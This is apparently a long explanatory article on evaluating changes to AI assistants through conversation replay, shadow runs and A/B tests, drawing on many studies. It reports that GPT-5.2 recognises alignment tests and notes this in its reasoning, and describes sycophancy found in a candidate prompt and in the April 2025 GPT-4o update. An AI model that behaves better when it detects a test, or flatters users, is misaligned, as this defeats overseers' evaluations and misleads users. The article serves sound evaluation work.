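A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users, so the test would underestimate the risk. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to read records of its own work and classify each one as a test or real use. For every kind of ordinary test, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. According to OpenAI's announcement, it also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

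Models can easily recognise ordinary tests by their format, which often includes exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py". A replayed conversation has few of these cues because it starts with something a real person wrote, including any typing errors and missing details. Most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests involved people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

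A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it during the test, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Such remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests. In simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations. The problem persists in newer models, and OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

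The shop should write its test messages the way customers write, because an assistant could easily recognise "Test case 14: customer requests refund outside policy" as a test. It is uncertain whether recognising the test would change its answer about refunds, since the OpenAI study measured recognition mainly because it matters for safety tests.

### When a team has no conversations of its own

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private records, and a new product has no records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the main study, forecasts from 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of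 two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

The public conversations were much less useful for faults involving tools and longer tasks. For six such kinds of misbehaviour, Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the conversations they sampled had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A company building an agent would learn little from such conversations about how the agent handles long tasks.

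### What replay leaves out

Each replay in the OpenAI study tests one reply and leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. If the shop replays the third message of a conversation, its new version is given two long answers from the old version, one of which may already have explained the return postage. After release, those earlier answers would be short too, and the customer might have asked a different third question. OpenAI's early experiments with simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its forecasts. But the forecasts were about misbehaviour in single replies, so the experiments are weak evidence about faults that build up over a conversation, such as a customer having to ask the same thing three times.

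Rare faults are easy to miss. If a fault affects one conversation in N, a team needs to replay about 3N conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. With 3,000 replays, the shop would probably see a fault that affects one conversation in 1,000. It would have only about a 26% chance of seeing a fault that affects one in 10,000, which would still reach two of its 20,000 customers a day. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. To catch rare but serious faults, such as revealing another customer's address, a team has to write tests that try to provoke them.

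Past conversations also can't include uses that don't exist yet. If the shop starts selling furniture in November, its October conversations won't contain a customer asking who will collect a faulty sofa.

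## What does running a change in shadow mode show?

In shadow mode, the new version of the shop's assistant would receive the first question about a faulty sofa as soon as a customer sent it.

### How a shadow run works

When a customer's message arrives, the shop's servers send it to the current version and send a copy to the candidate. The customer gets only the current version's answer. The servers log both answers, along with each version's tool calls, response time and cost. Rules or graders score the answers later. The candidate should run in the background, so that it doesn't delay the customer's reply if it is slow or crashes.

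The two answers will nearly always differ in wording, so the team has to decide which differences matter, such as those in the refund amount, the mention of return postage or the choice of tool. These can also differ by chance, as they did between repeated runs of System P. The team can measure how often this happens by first running the current version in shadow mode against itself. Because both versions receive the same requests, the team can then use the same paired comparison as in replay.

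The log also contains the customer's reply to the current version's answer. A grader that reads "Thanks, that's perfect" may favour that answer, so the team should hide everything after the two answers from the grader.

### What live requests add

Live requests show what customers are asking now, when they ask it and how much work arrives at once. The pattern of work is hard to reproduce from stored data, and Gretz and colleagues write that "no trace fully matches" live traffic. They say that an agent's input grows with each turn, one agent may start several others, and the model sits idle while tools run.

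A shadow run also uses connected services as they are at the time. The courier's tracking service may be slow in the evening, or someone may have rewritten a help page that morning. If the candidate looks up each parcel three times and the current version does so only once, the candidate might exceed the courier's request limit, but only at the busiest hour. A replay with simulated tool results would not reveal this.

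However, a shadow run adds to the load it is meant to measure. If both versions share servers, each may run more slowly than it would alone, and customers may wait longer. Copying only 5% of requests mostly avoids this, but then the shop learns little about how the candidate performs under full load.

### A refund agent that can't act twice

Suppose a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived cracked. The current version and the candidate both look up the order, but the current version then asks for a photo, while the candidate immediately tries to refund the $40.

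The test harness has to stop that refund, and the way it does this affects the rest of the test. If it returns an error, the candidate may apologise and hand the customer over to a human, which it wouldn't do after release. If it returns a simulated "refund issued", the candidate can carry on normally, but its next lookup in the real order database will show no refund. The simulation therefore has to record every simulated action and include it in later results.

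The customer then sends the photo that the current version asked for. The candidate would already have given the customer the money without asking for a photo, so the rest of the real conversation can't test what it would have done next. The team can stop scoring at the first different action, or give the candidate the real conversation history at every turn. The second option tests one reply at a time, as replay does. The team could also have a model play the customer, but then the remaining messages would no longer be live traffic.

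Two versions that would make the same decision can still appear to disagree. If both would issue a refund and the current version acts first, the candidate may find the refund already on the order and say so in its reply. The log would then show a disagreement caused only by timing. Giving both versions a copy of the order as it stood when the message arrived would prevent this.

The safest arrangement is to let the candidate read the shop's systems but not change them, make payments or send messages. Jarmak describes a weaker safeguard, meant for agents that crash and retry. The system records an identifier for each outside action, so a repeat with the same identifier can return the earlier result instead of acting again. This could stop a duplicate refund of $40, but it wouldn't stop the candidate from issuing a refund the current version would have refused.

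### No reaction from users

Customers never see the candidate's answers, so the shop can't find out whether they would like the shorter ones, ask the same question again, or give up and phone. It can only score the answers on qualities it believes matter to customers, such as whether an answer covers who pays for return postage.

Silent trials in medicine have the same problem. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating clinical AI, explains that a silent run can detect changes in the data or in a model's reliability, but measuring the model's effect on clinicians' decisions and patients' health requires a study in which clinicians see the output. An accurate alarm can still do harm if it goes off so often that staff stop paying attention. *AI as an intervention* recommends that silent trials measure something closely related to the outcome that matters. A shadow run can't show that the two are related,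 so the team has to establish that another way.

### Faults that sandbox tests missed

*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between shadow mode and earlier tests. The study used 18 sound upgrades and 24 with planted faults, all to software modules that a robot arm used to grasp, align and place objects. The upgrades went through tests in an isolated sandbox and then a shadow stage, in which they received the same inputs as the active module but did not control the arm.

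Shadow mode found 40% of the problems detected before activation, and the sandbox found the other 60%. On average, the sandbox found 24 cases per run in which an upgrade's behaviour had drifted in ways that mattered for the robot's safety policies, and shadow mode found 17 more. Shadow mode also found eight cases of unstable retrying, a fault the sandbox missed entirely.

The arm, the objects and the stream of inputs in this experiment were all simulated, and the researchers designed the faults themselves. The result is a good reason to test an upgrade under more than one set of conditions, but it doesn't show how much testing on real traffic would add. The 40% is a share of detections, not of faulty upgrades. Sandbox testing alone produced 48 detections per run, twice the number of faulty upgrades in the pool, so some upgrades were probably counted more than once.

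Qin and colleagues estimate that without the shadow stage, the share of activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour would have risen from 0% to 6.2%. They calculated this from the logs of the full process. The paper mentions a partial rerun that agreed to within two percentage points, but elsewhere lists such reruns as future work.

### What five tasks can reveal

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that uses a shadow run to approve changes automatically. When the system detects an overloaded agent, it has a model divide that agent's tools between two new agents. Both the old and new arrangements then handle the next five tasks, but users receive only the old one's answers. The new arrangement replaces the old one if a grader counts at least as many successes and it is also faster or exposes less sensitive data. The published algorithm has no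 step that blocks the new arrangement's tool calls during the shadow run, so a refund agent would need one, or it could issue the same refund twice.

Five tasks are too few to rule out even a common fault. A fault that affects one task in five has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of not appearing in any of five independent tasks.

| Tasks affected by the fault | Chance that five tasks all miss it | Tasks needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
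|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 33% | 14 |
| 1 in 20 | 77% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |

One observed failure may not block the change either, because the rule compares total successes. If the old arrangement succeeds on 90% of tasks and the new one on 70%, with independent results, the new one will still have at least as many successes in five tasks about 34% of the time. If both succeed on 90% of tasks, the new one will fail the same test 27% of the time. After a failed window, the system waits between five minutes and an hour before it can try again, so similarly poor arrangements may get several chances to pass.

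Sidik and colleagues acknowledge that a short window may miss regressions. Their main benchmark of 720 runs did not test the window, because it used stand-in tools and fixed each arrangement before the task began. The window appears in one logged trace, in which the researchers gave the agent a sequence of tasks chosen to overload it. The new arrangement passed, but one success is almost no evidence of how often the window would let a bad change through.

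### Company accounts

Companies have published little about what their shadow runs find. The nearest detailed account, *CARE* (2026), describes a system for improving customer-service agents in production. Each candidate is first tested in a simulation built from the current operating procedures. The system checks the resulting conversations for bad cases, and the candidate is then compared online with the deployed version. A fixed simulation suits agents that take actions, because every candidate can refund the same simulated order. But it misses what live requests would add, which may be why *CARE* also inspects real conversations, separately and continuously.

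### Silent trials in hospitals

Hospitals have published much more. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same method. Researchers run a model on current patients where the hospital plans to use it, and the clinicians treating those patients don't see its output.

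Many clinical models are easier to check than the shop's assistant, because they predict something that will happen anyway. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* tested a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted on admission how long each patient would stay. The model ran for six months in 2024, over 1,052 admissions, and the researchers could check each stored prediction against the actual stay. A refund conversation can't be checked this way, because the customer's next message depends on the answer they receive.

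*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports a large drop in a model's accuracy during a silent run. The model, which was not a language model, used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for an obstruction. In the original test, it had a 90% chance of ranking a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one. In a silent trial of 523 kidneys from August to December 2020, this fell to 50%, no better than guessing. At the chosen cut-off, the model marked every kidney as obstructed.

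The researchers first suspected differences in the new patients, who were younger and more often had the problem on the right side. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 51%. The main cause was the image files. The model had learned from processed JPEGs, but the new images were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Converting the new images to JPEGs raised the score to about 85%, but false alarms remained common. With the converted images, the model correctly cleared only about 30% of the unobstructed kidneys, compared with 69% in the original test. After retraining on both sets of patients, it cleared just over half in a second silent trial.

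If the hospital had gone straight from the original test to clinical use, doctors would have received a warning about every child. A test on stored images in the original format would have missed this, because the fault arose in the connection between the model and the hospital's current files. A language-model product can fail similarly if its document search starts returning text in a new format.

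Results for systems built on language models vary. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, a system ran silently for three months in 2025 on 884 clinical notes and did worse than it had on past notes. The researchers attribute the drop to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of cases. By contrast, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that a tool for predicting sepsis performed about as well on new patients as it had on past ones. A silent run is useful even when it finds no drop, because a hospital can't know beforehand which result it will get.

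Even in medicine, the quality of these trials is uneven. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. Most reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the outputs against what was true of the patients in that clinic. There are no formal guidelines, although Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that an international project is drafting guidance. Researchers also use the terms loosely. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* applies the term "shadow-mode" to an evaluation that used records of 493 past admissions and is closer to a replay.

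### Cost and privacy

If the shop runs both versions on all 20,000 daily conversations, it will pay for about twice as much model use. Copying 5% of them would give it 1,000 conversations a day for about 5% more. Grading one answer from each version per conversation would add $20 to $100 a day at Commey's rough rates. Sidik and colleagues' system also copies only a sample, and does so only when it proposes a change. They put the added cost at about 17% with five shadow tasks in every 30.

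Copied requests also contain names, addresses and complaints. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists two risks that apply to shadow mode. Logs may keep sensitive text longer than permitted, and using outside model services may conflict with patients' or customers' consent or with rules on where data may be stored. If the shop's candidate runs on a different company's model, every copied message goes to a company that the customer may never have agreed to deal with. When a customer asks the shop to delete their data, the shop must delete it from the shadow log too.

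The two hospital teams kept patient data on their own machines. Great Ormond Street ran its model on the hospital's infrastructure, and Kwong and colleagues' application sends nothing over the internet. A shop that rents its model can't do this, but it can remove personal details before copying a message. The candidate might then fail on requests that depend on those details, such as a complaint about a parcel sent to the wrong address, so the shop would have to leave them out of the comparison.

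## How does an A/B test measure a change, and how many users does it need?

In an A/B test, the shop shows the new version's answers to a random half of its customers to find out whether the 60-word limit helps them.

### Why assignment has to be random

An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new prompt over the same period, so the same outside events affect both groups. A simpler method would be to give everyone the new prompt on Monday and compare this week with last week, but a courier strike last week would then distort the comparison. Random assignment also makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, such as how patient people are. If their results differ by more than chance can explain, the prompt is the only systematic difference that could be the cause.

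A before-and-after comparison can be misleading, as a test at Google shows. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes a 54-day test of adding a planning step to an agent that designs app screens. Midway through the test, Google changed the models behind the agent for both groups. The rate of server errors in the control group, which never had the planning step, fell from 1.303% to 0.328%. If Google had given everyone the planning step on the day the models changed, it might have credited the step with removing three-quarters of the errors. Over the whole test, the error rate was about 5% higher in the group with the planning step than in the control group (0.799% against 0.762%).

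Users' memories are a weak substitute for a control group. During a test of a code-suggestion model in summer 2026, GitHub asked about 200 very active users to compare that week's suggestions with those of earlier weeks. Of the 25 who replied, none reported a decline. But GitHub surveyed only people who had the new model, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) acknowledges that faulty recall and self-selection may have affected the answers.

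### Setting up the test

The team has to choose whether to assign requests, sessions or users at random. If the shop assigned each request separately, a customer could get a long answer and then a short one in the same conversation, and nobody could tell which version had solved the problem. Assigning each session avoids this, but a customer who returns the next day may switch versions. Most of the tests described below therefore assign users. Zhang and colleagues' system mapped each user's ID to one of 1,000 buckets and gave 100 buckets to each version. The same ID always mapped to the same bucket, so returning users kept the same version.

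The team also chooses one main metric in advance, such as the share of customers who don't have to ask again within three days, though that metric may not capture what customers need. The guardrail metrics might include response time and invented refund promises. For each guardrail, the team should decide how large a loss it would accept and check that the confidence interval excludes anything worse, because a result that isn't statistically significant can still be compatible with a large loss. In the Google test, the task failure rate was 9.2% higher with the planning step. The difference was not significant, but the interval ran from −10.5% to +29.0%, so the data were compatible with a rise of more than a quarter.

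Finally, the team decides the length of the test. Whole weeks are best, because people who write on a Sunday may have different problems from those who write on a Tuesday.

### The sample-size rule

A widely used rule gives the number of users needed in each group:

*n* ≈ 16*σ*² / *δ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the outcome across users, and *δ* is the smallest effect worth detecting. *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) derives the formula's constant from 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, meaning that two identical versions will appear to differ in 5% of tests. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a true effect of size *δ* four times out of five.

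As with pass-or-fail test cases, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 if the assistant succeeds 60% of the time. Detecting a 3-point change takes 16 × 0.24 / 0.03² ≈ 4,300 customers per group. Detecting a 1-point change takes 38,400, nine times as many, because the rule divides by the square of the effect.

| Outcome | Change to detect | Customers per group | Days at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
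| Success, now 60% | 3 points | 4,300 | Under 1 |
| Success, now 60% | 1 point | 38,400 | 4 |
| Success, now 60% | 0.18 points | 1.2 million | 119 |
| Harm, now 1 in 10,000 | Doubling | 240,000 | 24 |
| Harm, now 1 in 100,000 | Doubling | 2.4 million | 240 |

The last column assumes that each of the shop's 20,000 daily conversations comes from a different customer and that half of the customers get each version. Even the shortest test should run for a week to cover every day of the week.

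The 0.18-point row corresponds to a relative change of only 0.3%, but many website changes have effects no larger than that. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) cites thousands of experiments at Microsoft's Bing in which the effect rarely exceeded 0.3%. Those experiments didn't test prompts, and a prompt edit can have a much larger effect. A team with only a few thousand users can detect large effects but is unlikely to find out whether a minor rewording helped.

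### Why rare harms escape

The variance of a rare outcome is almost equal to its rate. Suppose the new prompt doubles the rate of a serious error, such as telling a customer that a dangerous appliance is safe, from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The average rate across the two groups is 1.5 in 10,000, so the rule gives 16 × 0.00015 / 0.0001² = 240,000 customers per group. By the end of that test, about 24 customers in the old group and 48 in the new one would have received the dangerous advice. In a test sized to find a 1-point change in success, the shop would expect about four cases in the old group and eight in the new one, and would detect the doubling only about a fifth of the time.

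Even very large products run into this problem. In the Google test, each group generated more than two million screens, but users gave only 430 thumbs-down ratings in the control group and 366 in the group with the planning step. The rate was 14.6% lower in the second group, but the interval ran from −32.8% to +3.5%, so the test couldn't establish that the step made a difference. Graders can help because they can read far more conversations than users rate.

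### What goes wrong when a test is too small

A test with too few users often misses real effects, and it also exaggerates the effects it does find. When results are very noisy, a small true effect reaches statistical significance only if chance makes it look much larger than it is.

Kohavi and colleagues examined a published test of rounding the corners of page elements on a website. The change appeared to raise clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. They tested the same change on three large websites with about seven million users in total. Clicks rose by 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, and none of the increases was statistically significant. The original test had only about a 3% chance of detecting a 2% improvement. If 2% had been the true effect, a significant result would have overstated it about 28-fold on average.

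The same problem can appear early in a gradual release. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a redesigned customer assistant that 1,346 users tried while 1,328 kept the old one. The share of responses that transferred users to a human at their request fell from 5.60% to 3.08%, a clear result. The share of people who solved their own problem rose by 5.1 percentage points, but the uncertainty interval ran from −2 to +12. With an interval that wide, the test could reliably detect only gains of about 10 points or more. When the company gave the redesign to more users, the gain was smaller.

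Even a test of the right size can mislead if few ideas work. Kohavi and colleagues cite a median success rate of 10% among organisations that run many tests. Suppose a team tests 1,000 edits and 100 of them help. At 80% power, the team detects 80 of those. Of the 900 that do nothing, 2.5%, or about 22, will look like significant improvements by chance. So roughly 22% of the apparent winners do nothing, which is a good reason to repeat a test before building on a surprising result.

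### Looking early and stopping

The 5% error rate applies when the shop checks the results once, at the end of the test. If it checks ten times and stops at the first significant difference, two identical prompts will appear to differ about 19% of the time, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a significant result. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that with no limit on the number of checks, the error rate approaches 100%.

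Nine days into Zhang and colleagues' test, users with the planning step seemed to be asking for more corrections. Over the full 54 days, the two groups' rates were nearly identical, at 38.05% and 37.91%. If Google had stopped the test on day nine, it might have rejected the step for a fault it probably didn't have.

Some statistical methods let a team check results as often as it likes. One works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, as each result arrives, that the two versions differ. If they don't differ, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence of a difference at the 5% level, however often the team checked. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) tests a method of this kind on simulated surveys in which nothing had any effect, checking after every ten respondents from 100 to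 2,500. The method's false-positive rate stayed below 5%, while the rate for ordinary tests rose far above it. These methods give a wider confidence interval at any given moment, so a test that runs to its planned end needs more users for the same power.

Commercial platforms offer such methods. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes one used at Adobe. But the software may not follow the theory exactly. In one of the rounded-corner tests, Optimizely reported a *p*-value of 0.08, while an ordinary calculation at the planned end gave 0.20. A method that permits constant looking should normally be the more cautious one. Optimizely's reported confidence also rose and fell during the test, contrary to its documentation. The company attributed this to how its software groups data by time and resets after detecting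 a drift. A team can check its own platform by testing the current version against itself many times and counting the false alarms.

Even so, a team need not wait for the planned end of a test if customers are being harmed. Pausing over a suspected serious fault is reasonable even on weak evidence, because a false alarm only delays the test.

### Testing many metrics

If the shop compares two identical prompts on 20 independent metrics, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference. It may then invent an explanation for a difference that arose by chance.

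Zhang and colleagues report 17 measures for the full test and do not adjust the intervals for the number of comparisons. If the planning step had done nothing, about one of the 17 would have been significant by chance. Three were significant, showing fewer tasks finished within 100 seconds, more server errors and fewer daily active users. The slowdown is believable because an extra step takes time and the effect was much clearer before the model change (−2.2%, with an interval from −2.9% to −1.5%). The 1.3% drop in active users is less certain because its interval ran from −2.5% to −0.1%.

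A team that chooses one main metric in advance has only one chance of a false success. For the other metrics, it can divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 17 metrics, the threshold would be about 0.003, which none of the three full-test results would pass. This correction is strict when metrics overlap, so a near miss is still worth investigating.

### Unequal groups

If the shop assigns half of its customers to each prompt, the groups should be almost the same size. Suppose it records 10,000 customers with the old prompt and 9,600 with the new one. The standard error of the difference is √19,600 = 140, so the gap of 400 is nearly three standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 230 tests. The new version may sometimes crash before the system records the visit. The test would then leave out the customers with the worst experience, making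 the new prompt look better than it is.

Statisticians call this a sample ratio mismatch. *How to Measure Your App* (2020) lists wrong assignment and lost usage data among the causes. Kohavi and colleagues describe a Wikimedia Foundation test in which rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to lower results by 15%, which staff thought implausible. An outside statistician noticed that a bug had made the new version's share of the data drift between 50% and 100%. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) compares group sizes separately for new and returning users to locate such faults. Until the team finds the cause, it can't rely on any of the test's results, because the two groups may no longer be comparable.

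### Counting one person many times

A customer who writes five times is not five customers. Someone who finds short answers confusing will probably find all five confusing, so the later conversations add less information than the first. If each customer has *m* conversations and the results within one customer have correlation *r*, the variance is larger than for independent conversations by a factor of

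1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

With five conversations and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.8, so the shop needs 80% more conversations. If it ignored the correlation, it would find a significant difference between two identical prompts about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that would have taken one week by the ordinary calculation but needed four once they accounted for the correlation.

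The thumbs-down ratings in the Google test show the same effect. If every rating were independent, the gap between 430 and 366 would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is statistically significant. But the testing platform computed its interval for the gap from buckets of users, which allows for people who rate several screens, and that interval included zero.

People in a test can also be connected through someone else, such as a shared sales representative. Wang, Zhao and Ma (2027), in the conference paper *MAS4BE*, tested a system that simulates merchants with language models and uses the results to suggest which real merchants a sales team should contact. The researchers assigned 29,526 merchants to three groups of 9,842 for 28 days. They calculated that the smallest rise in first purchases they could detect was 0.55 percentage points, and the rule above gives almost the same figure.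 But only 30 sales representatives served all these merchants, and merchants with the same representative tend to have similar results. Accounting for this similarity raised the smallest detectable rise to about 0.68 points.

The measured rise in first purchases was 0.58 percentage points, from 1.85% to 2.43%, with an interval from 0.10 to 1.05. It remained significant under several methods of calculation, but the effect is smaller than the test could reliably detect, so the estimate may well be too high. In the third group, representatives had the same working arrangements without the simulation's suggestions, and first purchases rose by only 0.04 points, which supports the researchers' explanation.

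### Novelty

Users may react to a change because it is new. Customers who know the shop's assistant might ask extra questions in the first week because the short answers surprise them, then stop once they get used to the new style. Programmers might try a new coding model on more tasks than usual and lose interest later. A two-day test would mainly measure the first reaction. The shop can run the test for longer, plot the effect by how long each person has had the new version, and look separately at new customers, who never used the old one.

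### Groups that affect each other

The comparison also assumes that one group's version doesn't affect the other group. Suppose the shop's assistant saves useful answers in a cache for reuse. If both versions share the cache, customers in the old group will sometimes receive short answers written under the new prompt, and the difference between the groups will shrink. An agent that keeps shared notes can also pass what it learns in one group to the other. On a programming team, a developer with the old model may have to fix code that a colleague produced with the new one.

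Sharing human staff can also let one group affect the other. In *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026), the same pool of operators handled difficult conversations from both groups, which kept the quality of human help equal. But if a new version hands fewer customers to operators, the control group also gets a shorter queue, and the test understates the improvement.

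The shop can give each version its own cache and notes. When the people themselves are connected, it can assign whole teams or regions to a version, or switch everyone between the old and new versions in random time slots (a switchback experiment). Both approaches leave fewer independent units. If teammates' results are closely linked, a company with 3,000 programmers in 40 teams has closer to 40 observations than 3,000. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) adds that the effective number can be much lower still when groups differ greatly in size.

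### Needing fewer users

Much of the variation between users has nothing to do with the change. If some customers always ask hard questions, the shop can use their earlier conversations to predict how they will do and subtract the predictable part:

*Y*′ = *Y* − *θ*(*X* − *X̄*)

*Y* is a customer's result during the test, *X* is the same measure from before the test, *X̄* is its average, and *θ* is the slope that best predicts *Y* from *X*. If *X* and *Y* have correlation *ρ*, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − *ρ*². A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of customers needed, while 0.3 reduces it by only 9%. *X* has to come from before the test because the new prompt might otherwise change it, and subtracting it would then remove part of the effect.

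The adjustment helps more when people's behavior is more predictable. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for merchants' characteristics, their interval narrowed only from 0.10–1.05 to 0.12–1.02, about the same effect as adding 10% more merchants. The shop would benefit little from the adjustment with customers who contact it once a year, and not at all with new ones.

### Published tests of prompt edits

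Companies seldom publish A/B tests of prompt edits. The most detailed account comes from the makers of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot. *SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents studied recent conversations and drafted up to three new versions of the system prompt, which clinicians then reviewed. The company tested the new versions against the current prompt on randomly assigned users for about 48 hours. Its main metric was the share of users who came back the next day. It ran eight cycles and adopted a new prompt in seven.

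| Cycle | Main change in the adopted prompt | Measured gain | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First version written by the agents | 5.91% | 1.63% |
| 2 | Pacing of first sessions | 2.45% | 1.48% |
| 4 | Pacing and a ban on jargon | 1.52% | 1.10% |
| 5 | Honesty over agreeableness | 5.12% | 2.56% |
| 6 | A distinctive writing voice | 1.77% | 1.30% |
| 7 | More variety between turns | 3.09% | 1.91% |
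| 8 | Active identity construction | 6.53% | 2.53% |

Only cycles 5 and 8 passed the researchers' threshold for a convincing result on their own. Multiplying the measured gains gives a total improvement of 29.4%, which is too high because the company picked the candidate with the best result in each cycle, and the best of several noisy results is usually inflated by luck. The researchers corrected for this by pulling each result towards the average gain of all 19 candidates, 1.02%, and pulling noisier results further. In cycle 8, they kept only 27% of the result's distance from the average, which reduced the gain from 6.53% to about 2.5% (1.02 + 0.27 × (6.53 − 1.02)). The corrected total is 13.2%, with an interval from 4.4% to 22.7%.

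The total is less certain than a direct measurement. The company kept no group of users on the original prompt throughout, so the researchers had to link eight separate comparisons. Retention across the whole product rose by 13.7% over the same period, but Zhu and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because it is a before-and-after comparison. Each test was also short enough that the novelty of the change could have affected the result.

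The tests of the 19 candidates give a rare estimate of how much rewriting a prompt usually changes a main metric, in this case retention. In the researchers' model, the true effects have a typical spread of 1.88 percentage points around an average of 1.02%, so about 95% of such rewrites would change retention by between −2.7% and +4.7%. Most of these rewrites had small effects. The noise in a single 48-hour test was typically larger, at 3.05 points, so one test could rarely distinguish a good rewrite from a useless one.

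A guardrail metric showed a much larger effect in cycle 4, when the company tested a candidate prompt called "Conversational brevity". Its retention result was acceptable, but a grader found sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in 13.78% of its messages, compared with 2.72% under the current prompt. The other two candidates scored 2.16% and 2.41%, so an increase this large is unlikely to be noise. The company's rules barred the candidate from release. Each candidate was a complete revised prompt, so the test can't show that asking for shorter answers caused the rise. It does show that an edit can greatly change another behaviour while the main metric stays acceptable.

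The company could detect this because sycophancy was common. Safety violations were much rarer, occurring in 0.018% of messages under the current prompt in that cycle. To detect a doubling of that rate, the company would have needed about 133,000 messages per version, or more after accounting for users who sent several messages.

### Google's trial of a customised model

A much larger trial tested a change of model instead of a prompt edit. In *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering*, Kini, Chandra and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini on Google's own code and documents. In September 2025, they randomly assigned 29,000 Google developers to the customised or the ordinary model without telling them which they had. They analysed seven full working days of data, after calculating that this would give enough statistical power for most of the main metrics.

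With the customised model, developers needed 23.1% fewer rounds of conversation, and each turn finished 8.9% sooner. They accepted 4.5% more of the suggested code blocks, and the share of accepted code that survived into the final submission was 16.8% higher. Kini and colleagues report these differences as statistically significant but publish no confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how precise the estimates are.

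Some developers in the control group noticed that their model seemed worse and looked for ways around the experiment to "restore access" to the customised one. If any succeeded, the two groups became more alike, and the measured differences understate the true ones. The usual safeguard is to count everyone in their assigned group, whichever model they used. Removing the people who switched could make the groups differ in more than the model, because those people may be unusually skilled or demanding.

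The complaints also suggest that these developers had used the customised model before the test. For them, the trial measured the effect of losing a familiar tool, which may differ from the effect of gaining a new one, at least in the first week.

### When several changes share one test

A team that puts several changes into one A/B test learns only their combined effect. *Closing the Auto-Research Loop* (Wu and Hsieh, 2026) describes AI agents that improved the model that ranks search results at the travel company Trip.com. In offline tests, the agents' changes raised the ranking score by 0.083 points, on top of a 0.118-point gain from an earlier human design. The new model then entered the company's normal release process, where each A/B test covers many changes at once, so Wu and Hsieh make no claim about its effect on real users.

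Testing several edits as one bundle saves time, and their combined effect is easier to detect than several small ones. But a bundle can pass the test even if one of its edits is harmful. If four edits to the shop's prompt each raise success by 1 point, a fifth lowers it by 2, and the effects add up, the bundle gains 2 points and passes. The shop would have gained 4 points without the fifth edit.

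Separate tests are possible even on a crowded product. Spotify's *What is a Sample Size?* reports that 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the app's mobile home screen in 2025. The shop can also test two edits at once by deciding at random, separately for each edit, which customers get it. A quarter of customers then get neither edit, a quarter get both, a quarter get only the first, and a quarter get only the second. To measure the first edit, the shop compares everyone who has it with everyone who doesn't, so it needs no more customers than it would to test one edit.

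Detecting an interaction between two edits takes about four times as many users as detecting the effect of a single edit, if the interaction is as large as that effect. This makes it hard to identify a problem like the one in Claude Code, where the word limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes, through A/B tests alone. Ablations on stored tasks are easier, because the team can run every combination on the same tasks.

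## Why can an A/B test approve a change that harms users?

An A/B test with random assignment and enough users can reliably show how a change affects the metric a team has chosen, but not whether that metric reflects what is good for users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after users in an A/B test preferred it. The company withdrew the update within days because it was sycophantic.

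### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

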